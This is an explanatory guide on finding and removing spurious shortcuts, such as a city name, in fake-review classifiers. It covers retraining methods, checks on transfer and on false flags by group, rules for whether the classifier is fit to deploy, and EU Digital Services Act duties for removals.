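Here is an invented set of results:

| Held out | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 80% | 10% |
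| Product | 78% | 11% |
| Author | 71% | 10% |
| Platform | 77% | 26% |
| Month | 75% | 10% |
| Writing method (employees) | 38% | 10% |

The product result is not concerning. The nine-point fall when the data are split by author suggests that recognising individual fraudsters had raised the model's score on the random split, so 71% is the better estimate for new ones. On the other platform, the model flags honest customers more than twice as often. The tester should compute the AUC there, then explain the model's decisions on a sample of the wrongly flagged reviews and edit those reviews to see whether the decisions change.

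The model misses more than half of the employees' fake reviews, while honest reviewers are unaffected. To find out why, the tester can remove concrete details from those fakes and run the model again. If it now catches many more of them, it had been classifying reviews as honest because they showed knowledge of the hotel.

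## Removing a shortcut and checking again

Once edits or a transfer test have confirmed a shortcut, developers can change the text, the training data or the model. Changing the text is simplest, but it works only on cues that somebody can name. Changing the model can remove cues that nobody can write down as a rule, but it is harder to tell what else it removed.

### Deleting or masking the cue

The developers delete a cue such as "Chicago" from every training review, retrain the classifier, and delete the cue from every new review before scoring it. This method suits words that are easy to list and have no legitimate use in detecting fake reviews.

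Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no training in machine learning could choose which words to delete. They started with the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and scored only 57.3% on new web pages. Ten Mechanical Turk workers each read LIME explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, which produced 10 classifiers. They then showed each new version to five more workers and retrained again, which produced 50, and a third round done the same way produced 250.

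Average accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers did not know the pages existed. It rose more with varied posts chosen by submodular pick than with random posts. Workers averaged 3.6 minutes per round, or just under 11 minutes for three rounds, and removed about 200 words. Of those words, 174 were each chosen by at least half the workers. Agreement would probably be lower for fake reviews, so the designers' list should be used to decide doubtful cases.

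Masking replaces the word with a placeholder, which keeps the sentence intact but can also keep the cue. If "CITY" replaces "Chicago" in the invented collection of 800 reviews, it appears in the same 240 fake and 100 genuine reviews, so its odds ratio is still 4.5. Masking is more useful for making reviews on different subjects comparable, which is how *Masking domain-specific information for cross-domain deception detection* (Sánchez-Junquera, Villaseñor-Pineda and colleagues, 2020) used it.

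### Proxies for a deleted word

A proxy is another cue that carries the same signal. With "Chicago" gone, a classifier can still use "Hilton" or "Michigan Avenue".

Suppose 80% of the reviews that named Chicago also give the hotel's full name, compared with 10% of the others, and these rates are the same for fake and genuine reviews. The full name then appears in 52% of fakes (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 27.5% of genuine reviews (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1). Its odds ratio is 2.9, so deleting "Chicago" leaves much of the link with fake reviews in place.

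Proxies are easy to overlook. *ReMask* (2023) compares two programs that hide words specific to one category of product. In one product complaint, the older program hid several words but left the code "ax4000", which could identify the product just as well as its name.

The developers can search for proxies by training a simple model to predict from the edited text whether the original review named Chicago. They should use only genuine reviews, so that the model can't succeed by recognising fakes. If its AUC is well above 50%, its highest-weighted words are the candidates for deletion.

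Deleting words may not fully remove a shortcut when the cue is a general style. In Soldner and colleagues' experiment, the words left after heavy filtering could still be used to tell which website a review came from.

### Collecting the missing cases

"Chicago" is linked to fraud in the collection because too few genuine reviews name the city and too few fakes omit it. Adding 100 genuine reviews that name it and 200 fakes that don't would bring the share naming the city to 40% in both classes (200 of 500 genuine reviews and 240 of 600 fakes). Genuine reviews are usually cheaper to collect than confirmed fakes, so the developers could add only genuine ones instead. They would need 350 more that name the city, which would raise the share among genuine reviews to 60%, the same as among the fakes.

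This remedy also works on proxies if the new reviews are ordinary ones that mention hotels and streets the way other guests' reviews do. It fails if the new reviews come from a different website or year, because the classifier can then learn that difference.

Collecting the missing cases is also the only data-based remedy for the largest confound in the collection by Ott and colleagues, in which paid workers wrote all of the fake reviews and none of the genuine ones. The missing cases are honest reviews by paid workers and fake reviews by ordinary site members. Soldner and colleagues collected both honest and dishonest smartphone reviews from the same pool of paid participants.

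More varied data can also help developers find better cues. *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017) reports that features measuring advertising language improved the performance of classifiers trained in one of four domains and tested in the others. If people who invent a stay write like advertisers, as Qu and colleagues suspect, replacing the city name with these features might bring a classifier closer to deciding for the right reason.

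### Balancing the groups

If the missing cases exist but are rare, the developers can give them more weight in training. Each combination of label and cue is a group, and its weight is

weight = (reviews expected if cue and label were unrelated) / (reviews present)

In the invented collection, 340 of the 800 reviews name Chicago. If naming Chicago were unrelated to a review's class, 170 of the 400 reviews in each class would name it.

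| | Fake | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Names Chicago | 240 × 0.71 = 170 | 100 × 1.70 = 170 |
| Does not | 160 × 1.44 = 230 | 300 × 0.77 = 230 |

The developers can instead keep 100 reviews from each group, which discards half the data. Either way, the result depends heavily on the 100 genuine reviews that name the city, including any oddities they share. Weighting can't help if a group is empty. The Chicago collection, for example, has no honest reviews by paid workers.

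The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. A classifier that flags every review naming the city has a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it misclassifies every genuine review that names the city.

The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels make 2,048 combinations, most of them nearly empty. Ravuru and Srivastava instead balance the groups for one cue at a time and pool the results, which needs only four groups per cue when there are two labels. Another method, Just Train Twice, needs no groups. It trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on their toxic-comment data because BERT got too few examples wrong, about 3%.

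### Adding edited examples

Edited copies of existing reviews can supply cases that nobody can collect. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid Mechanical Turk workers 65 cents per text to reverse the opinion in about 2,400 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes.

Rewriting reviews to reverse their opinion can remove a shortcut such as the word "horror". The word occurred more often in negative film reviews, and a linear model learned to treat it as a sign of a negative review. When a worker rewrote a negative review of a horror film as a positive one, "horror" stayed in the text and so appeared under both labels. In the combined original and rewritten reviews, the word no longer predicted the opinion.

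The table compares training sets of equal size.

| Training reviews | Linear model, original test reviews | Linear model, revised test reviews | Linear model, Yelp | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 89.4% |

Training on the combined set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and three outside sources (Amazon, Twitter and Yelp). However, the edits left traces that let a BERT model tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time.

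Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that when an edit reverses the label, the model learns to rely on what changed and ignore what stayed the same, which may include good evidence. If every edit swaps a verb, such as "eating" for "drinking", the model may stop responding to a change from "two children" to "three children".

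They first showed this in a simplified linear model, with intended and spurious cues of equal total strength. Adding edited examples made the model worse than adding none if the edited cues accounted for less than about 77% of the intended signal. They then trained RoBERTa on sentence pairs that people had edited only by inserting words. It scored 79.3% on new pairs of that kind but 55.0% on pairs edited by changing a negation. A model trained on unedited pairs scored 69.3% on the negation pairs.

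When all types of edit were included, the benefit on a different collection of sentence pairs disappeared above about 2,000 training examples. On that collection, RoBERTa, which learns from more general text than BERT does, scored 70.0% with edited examples and 73.8% without. The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, because sentences containing "no" or "not" were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data. On test pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

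More varied edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, more natural changes to texts. These edits improved opinion classification and in some settings worked better than edits by people.

Fake reviews need a different kind of edit, because rewording can't turn a fake into an honest review. The developers can add a copy of each review with the same label, removing the city name if it was there and inserting it if it wasn't. Each class then has 800 texts, 400 of which name Chicago. With these edits, the model learns to ignore what changed, so it is less likely to neglect good evidence in the way Joshi and He describe. But it can still use hotel and street names as proxies for the city, because they are the same in both copies.

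The inserted words can also become a new cue. If a program always inserts "in Chicago", it does so in 300 genuine reviews but only 160 fakes, and that exact phrase starts to count towards "genuine". Copying the varied ways real guests mention the city is safer.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer gives a weight to each feature that the earlier layers compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) starts from the finding that ordinary training produces both useful and spurious features, so it may be enough to change those weights. The method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

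1. Train the network in the usual way on all the data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer, usually by logistic regression, on a smaller dataset in which every group is the same size.

Suppose a network has one feature for the city name and one for bursts of posting, and its last layer gives them weights of 1.5 and 1.2. In the balanced data, the city name doesn't predict whether a review is fake, so a new last layer fitted on that data gives it a weight close to zero. The weight for bursts stays high. For a BERT model with 768 features and two classes, the new layer has 768 weights and one bias, which take little computing time to fit.

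Last-layer retraining still needs balanced groups, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) shows. It also fails if the useful information never reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

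### Letting people switch off features

People can also decide which features the last layer may use. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worked with small networks that had 30 features each. For each feature, they drew a cloud of the phrases that activated it most and asked ten Mechanical Turk workers which class the cloud suggested. If most workers disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off. They then retrained the last layer on the original data.

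On the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, this removed about 14 of the 30 features, many of which had responded to people's names. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues collected.

They also tested networks that judged whether clothing reviews were positive. One feature responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in praise from parents. Switching off six such features improved the average F1 score on reviews of music, mixed products and restaurants, though by less than in the religion task.

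The method did worse when one feature combined a good cue with a bad one. In abusive language detection, some features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which contain both an insult and a reference to women. The workers kept these features, and the networks' gender bias increased. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gender, 18 out of 30. That reduced the bias in the original data but lowered F1 by about four points.

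An advantage for fake-review detection is that nobody has to supply the missing groups. Marks and colleagues likewise switched off features when gender and occupation coincided completely in their training data. But a person has to recognise which features are irrelevant to fraud, and checking 30 features is much easier than checking BERT's 768.

### Subtracting what a biased model predicts

Another approach is to train a small model that sees only the suspect cues, such as the city name or the punctuation. During training, the developers add its log-odds to those of the main model:

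z(combined) = z(main) + z(bias only)

Training adjusts the main model so that the sum of the two models' log-odds gives the right label. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use z(main) alone. They call this a product of experts because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the result.

In the invented collection, the bias-only model gives a score of ln(240/100), or 0.88, to a review that names Chicago and ln(160/300), or −0.63, to one that doesn't. The difference, 1.50, is the word's full weight when it is the only cue. Because the sum already includes this weight, the main model gains nothing by learning it again.

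This method can handle many weak cues at once and changes the whole network instead of only its last layer. But the bias-only model may also pick up legitimate evidence. If dishonest reviewers punctuate a little differently, for example, the main model will lose that signal too. If the bias-only model is nearly always right, the main model has few examples left from which to learn anything else.

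### Erasing a direction

If a network represents the city name as a direction u in its activations, a program can remove the part of each activation h that points that way:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

LEACE computes what to erase so that no linear model can recover the cue from the result, though a non-linear model might still be able to. Erasing a direction also removes the part of any other feature that lies along it. For example, if the erased direction u has length one and the direction for posting bursts has a cosine of 0.6 with u, only 64% of the posting-burst direction's squared length remains.

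Ravuru and Srivastava show how much this overlap can reduce accuracy. When they used LEACE to erase the directions for eight groups of opinion words in a film-review classifier, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They had found from earlier edits that the classifier did not depend on those particular words, but the erased directions also carried the general sense of praise and blame that it needed. Retraining the last layer to balance the same words left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.9%.

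### Why no remedy wins everywhere

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods on two tasks, using the cues that UNMASK had discovered and verified. In the first, BERT classified comments as toxic or not. The researchers divided the test comments into 16 groups by label and by which of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, a comment mentioned. In the second, BERT classified sentence pairs from HANS, which tests whether a model labels two sentences as agreeing because they share words. Guessing scores 50% on HANS. All figures are averages over three training runs.

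| Remedy | Toxic comments, worst group | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | No real gain |
| Bias-only model subtracted | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Bias-only model subtracted and groups reweighted | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Direction erased | 65.4% | No real gain |

The method that worked best on toxic comments did not help on HANS. The largest gain on HANS, 12.6 points, came from the method that ranked last among the remedies in the table on toxic comments. Final HANS scores varied considerably between runs, but their standard deviation of 4.4 points was much smaller than the gain. Erasing directions also lowered BERT's score on ordinary sentence pairs by about 15 points.

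Ravuru and Srivastava explain that changing only the last layer of a frozen network can't correct grammatical patterns spread across three labels. A toxic-comment classifier is probably easier to repair because the network already has separate features for insults and for mentions of religion, and only the weights on them are wrong. On HANS, BERT may never have learned the grammar it needs, so the whole network has to change. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS without any remedy, and the best remedy added only 4.1 points.

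Retraining the last layer reduced BERT's overall accuracy on toxic comments from 92.6% to 91.0%. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% in earlier work that used groups labelled by people, so automatically discovered cues can apparently replace human labelling. Leaving out one cue that the stricter edits had not confirmed added 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

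A remedy can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Ravuru and Srivastava subtracted a bias-only model, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's cues and 69.3% with a plain list of ten words chosen by PMI. UNMASK's cues did better in all eight groups of harmless comments but worse in all eight groups of toxic ones. Similarly, a hotel-review classifier might flag fewer honest reviews that name Chicago but miss more fake ones that name it.

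The best way to remove a shortcut from a fake-review classifier depends mostly on the cue and the available data. If the cue is a city name, deleting it is a sensible first attempt. If the cue is an account with few friends, balancing the groups or retraining the last layer is more suitable, since such accounts include both honest and fraudulent examples. If the classifier relies on the style of paid workers, the developers probably need new data.

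### Repeating the checks

After applying a remedy, the auditor repeats the edits, the transfer test and the search for new cues. The invented example below has two rounds of deletion, with shifts given in log-odds.

| Measurement | Original model | "Chicago" deleted | Hotel and street names deleted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 88% | 87% | 82% |
| Mean shift when an edit removes "Chicago" | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
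| Mean shift when an edit removes hotel and street names | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Fakes caught on another platform | 54% | 55% | 63% |
| Genuine reviews flagged on that platform | 26% | 25% | 15% |

After the first deletion, the edit to "Chicago" has no effect, but this proves nothing, because a program now removes the word before the classifier sees it. In the third row, the retrained model reacts three times as strongly to hotel and street names as the original did, so it has replaced one shortcut with another. The results on the other platform have hardly changed, which supports this conclusion.

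After the second deletion, neither edit can have any effect, so the auditor needs new evidence. Attributions on the retrained model may show that another cue has gained weight. Punctuation-only and length-only models can show whether the edited training data still contain an easy way to separate the classes. The auditor then needs to test any new suspected shortcut with its own edits.

Held-out accuracy should fall if the shortcut had inflated it. In this example it drops by six points while the classifier improves on the other platform, much as it did in the newsgroup experiments. If held-out accuracy hardly moves, the classifier may now rely on a proxy for the shortcut, or the shortcut may have contributed little. If accuracy falls on both the held-out reviews and the other platform, the remedy has probably removed useful evidence, and the developers should try a narrower one.

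Each round should use reviews that the developers did not use to choose the remedy. If they try ten remedies and keep the one that scores best on the other platform, that score will be too high, partly because they selected the remedy for it. They can avoid this by setting aside reviews from a further platform and testing only the final model on them.

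## Deciding whether the classifier is fit to deploy

The final tests measure the share of fakes that the classifier catches and the share of genuine reviews that it wrongly flags. How these rates affect customers depends on the base rate, the share of submitted reviews that are fake.

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 reviews and 10% are fake. A classifier catches 90% of the 100,000 fake reviews and wrongly flags 10% of the 900,000 genuine ones, so 90,000 of its flags are correct and 90,000 are wrong. It is 90% accurate, yet half the reviews it flags are genuine. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine reviews, it would make 9,000 wrong flags, and 91% of its flags would be correct.

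The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a review is fake × (catch rate / false-flag rate)

If 10% of reviews are fake, the odds that a given review is fake are 1 to 9. When the classifier flags a review, those odds are multiplied by the share of fakes it catches divided by the share of genuine reviews it wrongly flags. If it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine reviews, the odds that a flagged review is fake are even. If it wrongly flags only 1%, they are 10 to 1. Catching every fake would then raise the odds only to about 11 to 1, while halving the false-flag rate would double them to 20 to 1.

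The table shows how the share of right flags changes with the base rate when the classifier catches 90% of fakes.

| Share of reviews that are fake | Right flags at a 10% false-flag rate | Right flags at a 1% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Few sites know which row applies to them. LBC's *How do you spot a fake online review?* reports that Truth Engine, a technology firm, claims up to 50% of online reviews are fake. The figures that platforms publish are usually much lower, but they measure something else.

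### Why removals are not a fraud rate

The review platform Trustpilot (2026) reports that it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, 11% of the 70 million submitted that year. Automated technology made 91% of these removals, and a team of over 200 specialists made the rest. The 91% figure doesn't measure what share of all fake reviews the technology caught, or what share of its removals were correct.

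The 11% is not a measured fraud rate either, because it leaves out the fakes that stayed up and includes any genuine reviews that came down. If r is the share of reviews removed, c the share of fakes caught and f the share of genuine reviews wrongly removed, the share of fakes is

π = (r − f) / (c − f)

Very different fraud rates are compatible with removing 11%. The catch rates and false-removal rates below are invented.

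| Fakes caught | Genuine reviews removed | Implied share of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 20.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 7.1% |

Some fake reviews get through. The consumer organisation Which? signed up to brokers who sell reviews, and its fake reviews appeared on Google, even though Google had said that automated systems scan every review before publication.

A rise in removals is equally hard to interpret. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million reviews in 2024, or 7% of submissions, and attributes the increase to its growth and better detection. If 20% of submissions were fake in both years and the false-removal rate stayed at 1%, catching 51% of fakes instead of 31% would account for the whole rise in removals from 7% to 11% of submissions.

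A site can estimate its base rate of fake reviews by investigating a random sample of all submissions, including those the classifier passed. If investigators find 100 fakes among 1,000 reviews, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Investigators need booking records and account histories because people are bad at spotting fakes from the text alone.

### Reading two accuracy figures

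In 2026, the University of East London presented a detector with an accuracy of 93% on Amazon reviews and 91% on Yelp reviews. Either figure could be impressive or nearly worthless, depending on what share of the test reviews belongs to the larger class.

*Leveraging Stacking Framework for Fake Review Detection in the Hospitality Sector* reports that 10.27% of reviews count as fake in YelpNYC and 13.23% in YelpChi, two standard Yelp collections. A program that calls every review genuine would therefore be 89.7% accurate on YelpNYC and 86.8% accurate on YelpChi. If the 91% comes from such a collection with its original proportions, the detector beats that program by only one to four percentage points. If the researchers balanced the classes first, random guessing would be 50% accurate, and the detector beats it by 41 points.

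Even when the proportion of fakes is known, accuracy doesn't determine the two important rates, which are the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine reviews wrongly flagged. In a collection with 10.27% fakes, a model that catches 30% of them and wrongly flags 2% of genuine reviews is 91% accurate. A model that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 9% of genuine reviews is also 91% accurate. The first would miss most of the fakes, and the second would wrongly flag more than four times as many genuine reviews.

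A commonly used collection of Amazon reviews has 21,000 reviews, half of them fake. If the 93% comes from data like these, it is 43 points above guessing. But *Online Fake Review Detection Using Supervised Machine Learning And BERT Model* (2023) explains that Amazon itself identified the fakes in that collection, so a high score would show agreement with Amazon's decisions, including any mistakes. Also, on a site where 10% of reviews are fake, only about 60% of the flags would be right, even if the model classified 93% of both fake and genuine reviews correctly.

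The East London work also covers mismatches between a review's star rating and the sentiment of its text, such as five stars above a complaint. Even if mismatches are more common among the reviews labelled fake, that correlation doesn't establish that the detector uses them. Establishing that would require editing reviews and checking whether the detector's output changes. The correlation also doesn't establish that a mismatch indicates dishonesty. An honest customer may click the wrong star or write sarcastically, and the program that measures sentiment may misclassify a phrase like "not bad at all". If a language model wrote the fakes, the mismatches might show only that it followed instructions poorly.

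Other evidence doesn't settle whether to accept a mismatch between a review's words and its rating as a cue, so designers who start with this cue should put it under "undecided". *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) found that the percentages of positive and negative words did not help to predict Yelp's labels, while information about the reviewer helped most. But that study did not compare the words with the review's own rating.

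### Proposed acceptance criteria

The limits below are a proposal, not an established standard, and a site with different risks could reasonably choose others. It should set them before anyone sees the final results, because a narrow failure is easy to excuse afterwards.

| Criterion | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts | For every tested cue that must not matter, the 95% interval for the mean paired shift lies between −0.20 and +0.20 in log-odds, and the edit changes at most 1% more decisions than a harmless edit does |
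| False flags | The upper 95% confidence limit is below 1%, both for all genuine reviews and for each group that the site has named |
| Transfer | On a platform and a kind of fake writer absent from training, the classifier catches at least half the fakes and wrongly flags less than 2% of genuine reviews |
| Record | Another team could repeat every test from the written account |

A shift of 0.20 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.22. With a threshold of 0.90, it can raise a review past the threshold only if the review already scores at least 0.88. The second half of the criterion is needed because an average can hide a severe effect on a few people. For example, if a cue adds 3 to the log-odds of 5% of reviews and nothing to the others, the mean shift is only 0.15.

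The record should include the source of the labels, the model version, the threshold, the number of reviews in each test, and every cue the auditors tested, including those that had no effect. It should also list the cues they did not test. Otherwise, someone who finds no mention of dialect may assume the auditors checked it and found no problem.

### False-flag rates by group

A classifier can have an acceptable overall false-flag rate and still wrongly flag too many genuine reviews from a particular group. Trustpilot reports that over 23 million people wrote their first review in 2025, so about a third of that year's submissions came from first-time reviewers. If they also wrote a third of the genuine reviews, an overall false-flag rate of 1% could mean a rate of 2.6% for first-time reviewers and 0.2% for everyone else.

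Three groups deserve separate tests on any site, because ordinary fraud cues could count against them:

- **Second-language writers.** Warwick Business School's *Researchers examined 260,000 reviews to find 12 common characteristics* lists misspellings and grammatical errors among the signs of a fraudulent post. They are also common in honest reviews by people writing in a language they are still learning.
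- **First-time reviewers.** They have no history to count in their favour, and Yelp's filter tended to hide reviews by people like them.
- **Short reviews.** *A Multi-Embedding Convergence Network on Siamese Architecture for Fake Reviews* (2024) uses 40,432 product reviews in which the computer-generated fakes are shorter than the real ones. In the Yelp data of *Fact or Factitious?*, longer reviews were a sign of a genuine author. A classifier trained on either could penalise customers who write one sentence.

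A travel site should also test the classifier on honest vacationers, who can post several delayed reviews together after a trip. The Brighter Side of News' *Yelp study finds reviewer behavior outperforms text as an anomaly signal* describes Irem Onder's analysis of more than five million Yelp reviews, which used two anomaly-detection methods to pick out 5,901 unusual accounts. These accounts averaged 9.22 reviews in their busiest fortnight. Ordinary users averaged 1.46, but long-standing members of Yelp Elite, a group the platform recognises, averaged 4.03. Nobody had verified that the unusual accounts were fraudulent.

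As in the quick screen for shortcuts, the auditor should compare flag rates among genuine reviews only. This requires genuine reviews whose writers the site can identify. The site could invite customers with confirmed bookings to write reviews and ask them which languages they grew up with. Guessing a writer's first language from spelling mistakes would miss non-native speakers who make few.

The groups need to be fairly large. With 300 genuine reviews, a group meets the 1% limit only if the classifier flags none of them. With 1,000, it can flag up to four, but five would put the upper confidence limit just above 1%. A small site may be unable to collect that many genuine reviews for a group, and could then leave decisions on that group to people until it has enough data.

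### Automatic removal, human review or rejection

Automatic removal makes sense only when the probability of fraud is high enough to justify the risk of silencing an honest customer. If removing a genuine review does harm H and removing a fake brings benefit B, the site should remove a review when

p > H / (H + B)

If the site considers a wrongful removal 19 times as bad as a missed fake, it should remove a review only when the probability that the review is fake is above 0.95.

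The model's fraud score often differs from this probability. Most of the classifiers described so far learned from equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, so their scores reflect a base rate of 50%. On a site where 10% of reviews are fake, correcting for this lowers the log-odds of each score by ln 9, or about 2.2. A score of 0.90 then corresponds to a probability of only 0.50, and a review needs a score of 0.994 to have a probability of 0.95. The correction assumes that the scores were accurate on balanced data and that fake and genuine reviews on the site resemble those in training. A site can check the correction by investigating a sample of high-scoring reviews.

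The three outcomes could follow from the tests like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The classifier meets the criteria, and at least 95% of flags above some higher threshold are right in every group | Remove automatically above that threshold and send the other flags to people |
| It meets the criteria, but no threshold reaches 95% | Send every flag to people |
| It fails a criterion | Reject it, repair it and test again |

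Human review reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose reviewers check the 90,000 correct flags and 90,000 wrong ones from the first example, confirming 90% of the correct flags and overturning 80% of the wrong ones. The site would still remove 18,000 genuine reviews along with 81,000 fakes. If each reviewer handled 100 cases a day, checking all 180,000 flags would take about eight people a year.

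An 80% correction rate may be optimistic for people who see only the text and the classifier's verdict. In the hotel experiments, participants followed most of the classifier's decisions whether or not they had good reason to. People checking the classifier's decisions should have the account's history and any booking record, and should judge the review before they see the score.

Human review is also a poor remedy for a confirmed shortcut. If the classifier treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, it will send moderators too many honest reviews that name the city and miss fakes that don't. The site should therefore reject the model even if people would make every final decision. If the failure is confined to one category, such as reviews of doctors, the site may be able to keep the model for the other categories.

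### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online services that store or publish users' posts to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include demotion as well as removal, so a site can't avoid the duty by moving suspected fake reviews to the bottom of the page. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a site hides a review only because it knows little about the writer, without alleging any breach.

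The commentary *Article 17* explains that the statement must describe the action and the reasons for it, identify the facts the provider relied on, and disclose any automated decision-making. The duty does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content. This exception may apply to bulk campaigns of fake reviews, but it would not cover a site that wrongly removed one customer's honest review.

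These requirements make faithfulness matter in practice, because a site can't identify the facts behind a decision without knowing what its classifier uses. They don't clearly require a list of model weights.

*Article 20* also requires platforms to have an effective internal system for complaints about decisions such as removing a review, restricting its visibility or closing an account. If a complaint shows that the content was neither illegal nor against the terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, according to Prighter's copy. It must also give the complainant a reasoned decision and information about out-of-court settlement. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which may not rest solely on automated means, so a site that removes reviews automatically will still need people to handle complaints.

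*All DSA Articles* notes that Article 19 exempts micro and small platforms from most platform-specific duties, including the complaint system. The duty to provide a statement of reasons is in a separate section that covers all hosting providers.

Customers can also get outside help. The *Digital Services Act* (Council of the EU, 2022) states in recital 149 that users should be able to appoint an organisation to exercise their rights, and that some organisations are particularly good at detecting mistaken moderation decisions. Recital 118 provides for complaints to the national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. An organisation that collected many complaints might notice a pattern that no individual customer could see, such as a high number of removals among second-language writers.

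### Openness and evasion

Specific reasons help honest customers correct a mistake, but they also help fraudsters avoid the next removal. *Fraudulent review detection model focusing on emotional expressions and explicit aspects* (2021) notes that spammers learn from their mistakes and change tactics. A spammer who learns that posting nine reviews in a day led to a removal may post two a day instead.

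Secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, because large operators can experiment. The Singapore provider replaced reviews that platforms deleted, so it had a reason to notice which ones survived. A customer who writes one review a year can't learn that way, so they depend on the explanation.

Disclosing a cue also does more harm when writers of fake reviews can easily change it. Anyone can remove a city name or an exclamation mark in seconds. A plausible posting history is harder to produce. According to The Brighter Side of News, Onder argues that it takes time and coordination, while a convincing paragraph can be written quickly. Most of the cues that are easy to change are also on the list of cues that must not affect the classifier's decisions. Disclosure should therefore do less harm to a classifier that has passed the shortcut tests than to one that depends on a secret list of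 words.

A sensible compromise is to tell the customer the facts of the case and keep the thresholds and weights private. A notice might read: "We removed your review of the Lakeview because its text is almost identical to four other reviews from your account, which breaks our rule against duplicate reviews. An automated system made this decision. You can ask a member of staff to reconsider it." The customer can contest these facts, perhaps by explaining that she stayed at five hotels in the same chain. A fraudster learns that duplicates are risky, which most already know, but not how similar two reviews can be without being flagged.

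### Signs that should reopen the decision

The site should repeat the relevant tests if staff uphold a growing share of complaints, if removals rise sharply in one group, or if a random sample of published reviews contains more fakes than before. Complaints alone will miss some wrongful removals, because many honest customers will not complain.

A newly discovered method of fraud is another reason to retest. Warwick Business School's *Core 10* acknowledges that the 12 characteristics may have to change if fraudsters adapt. The site should also retest after any change to the model, its threshold or its input data. If it uses a commercial language model, it needs to know when the supplier updates that model.
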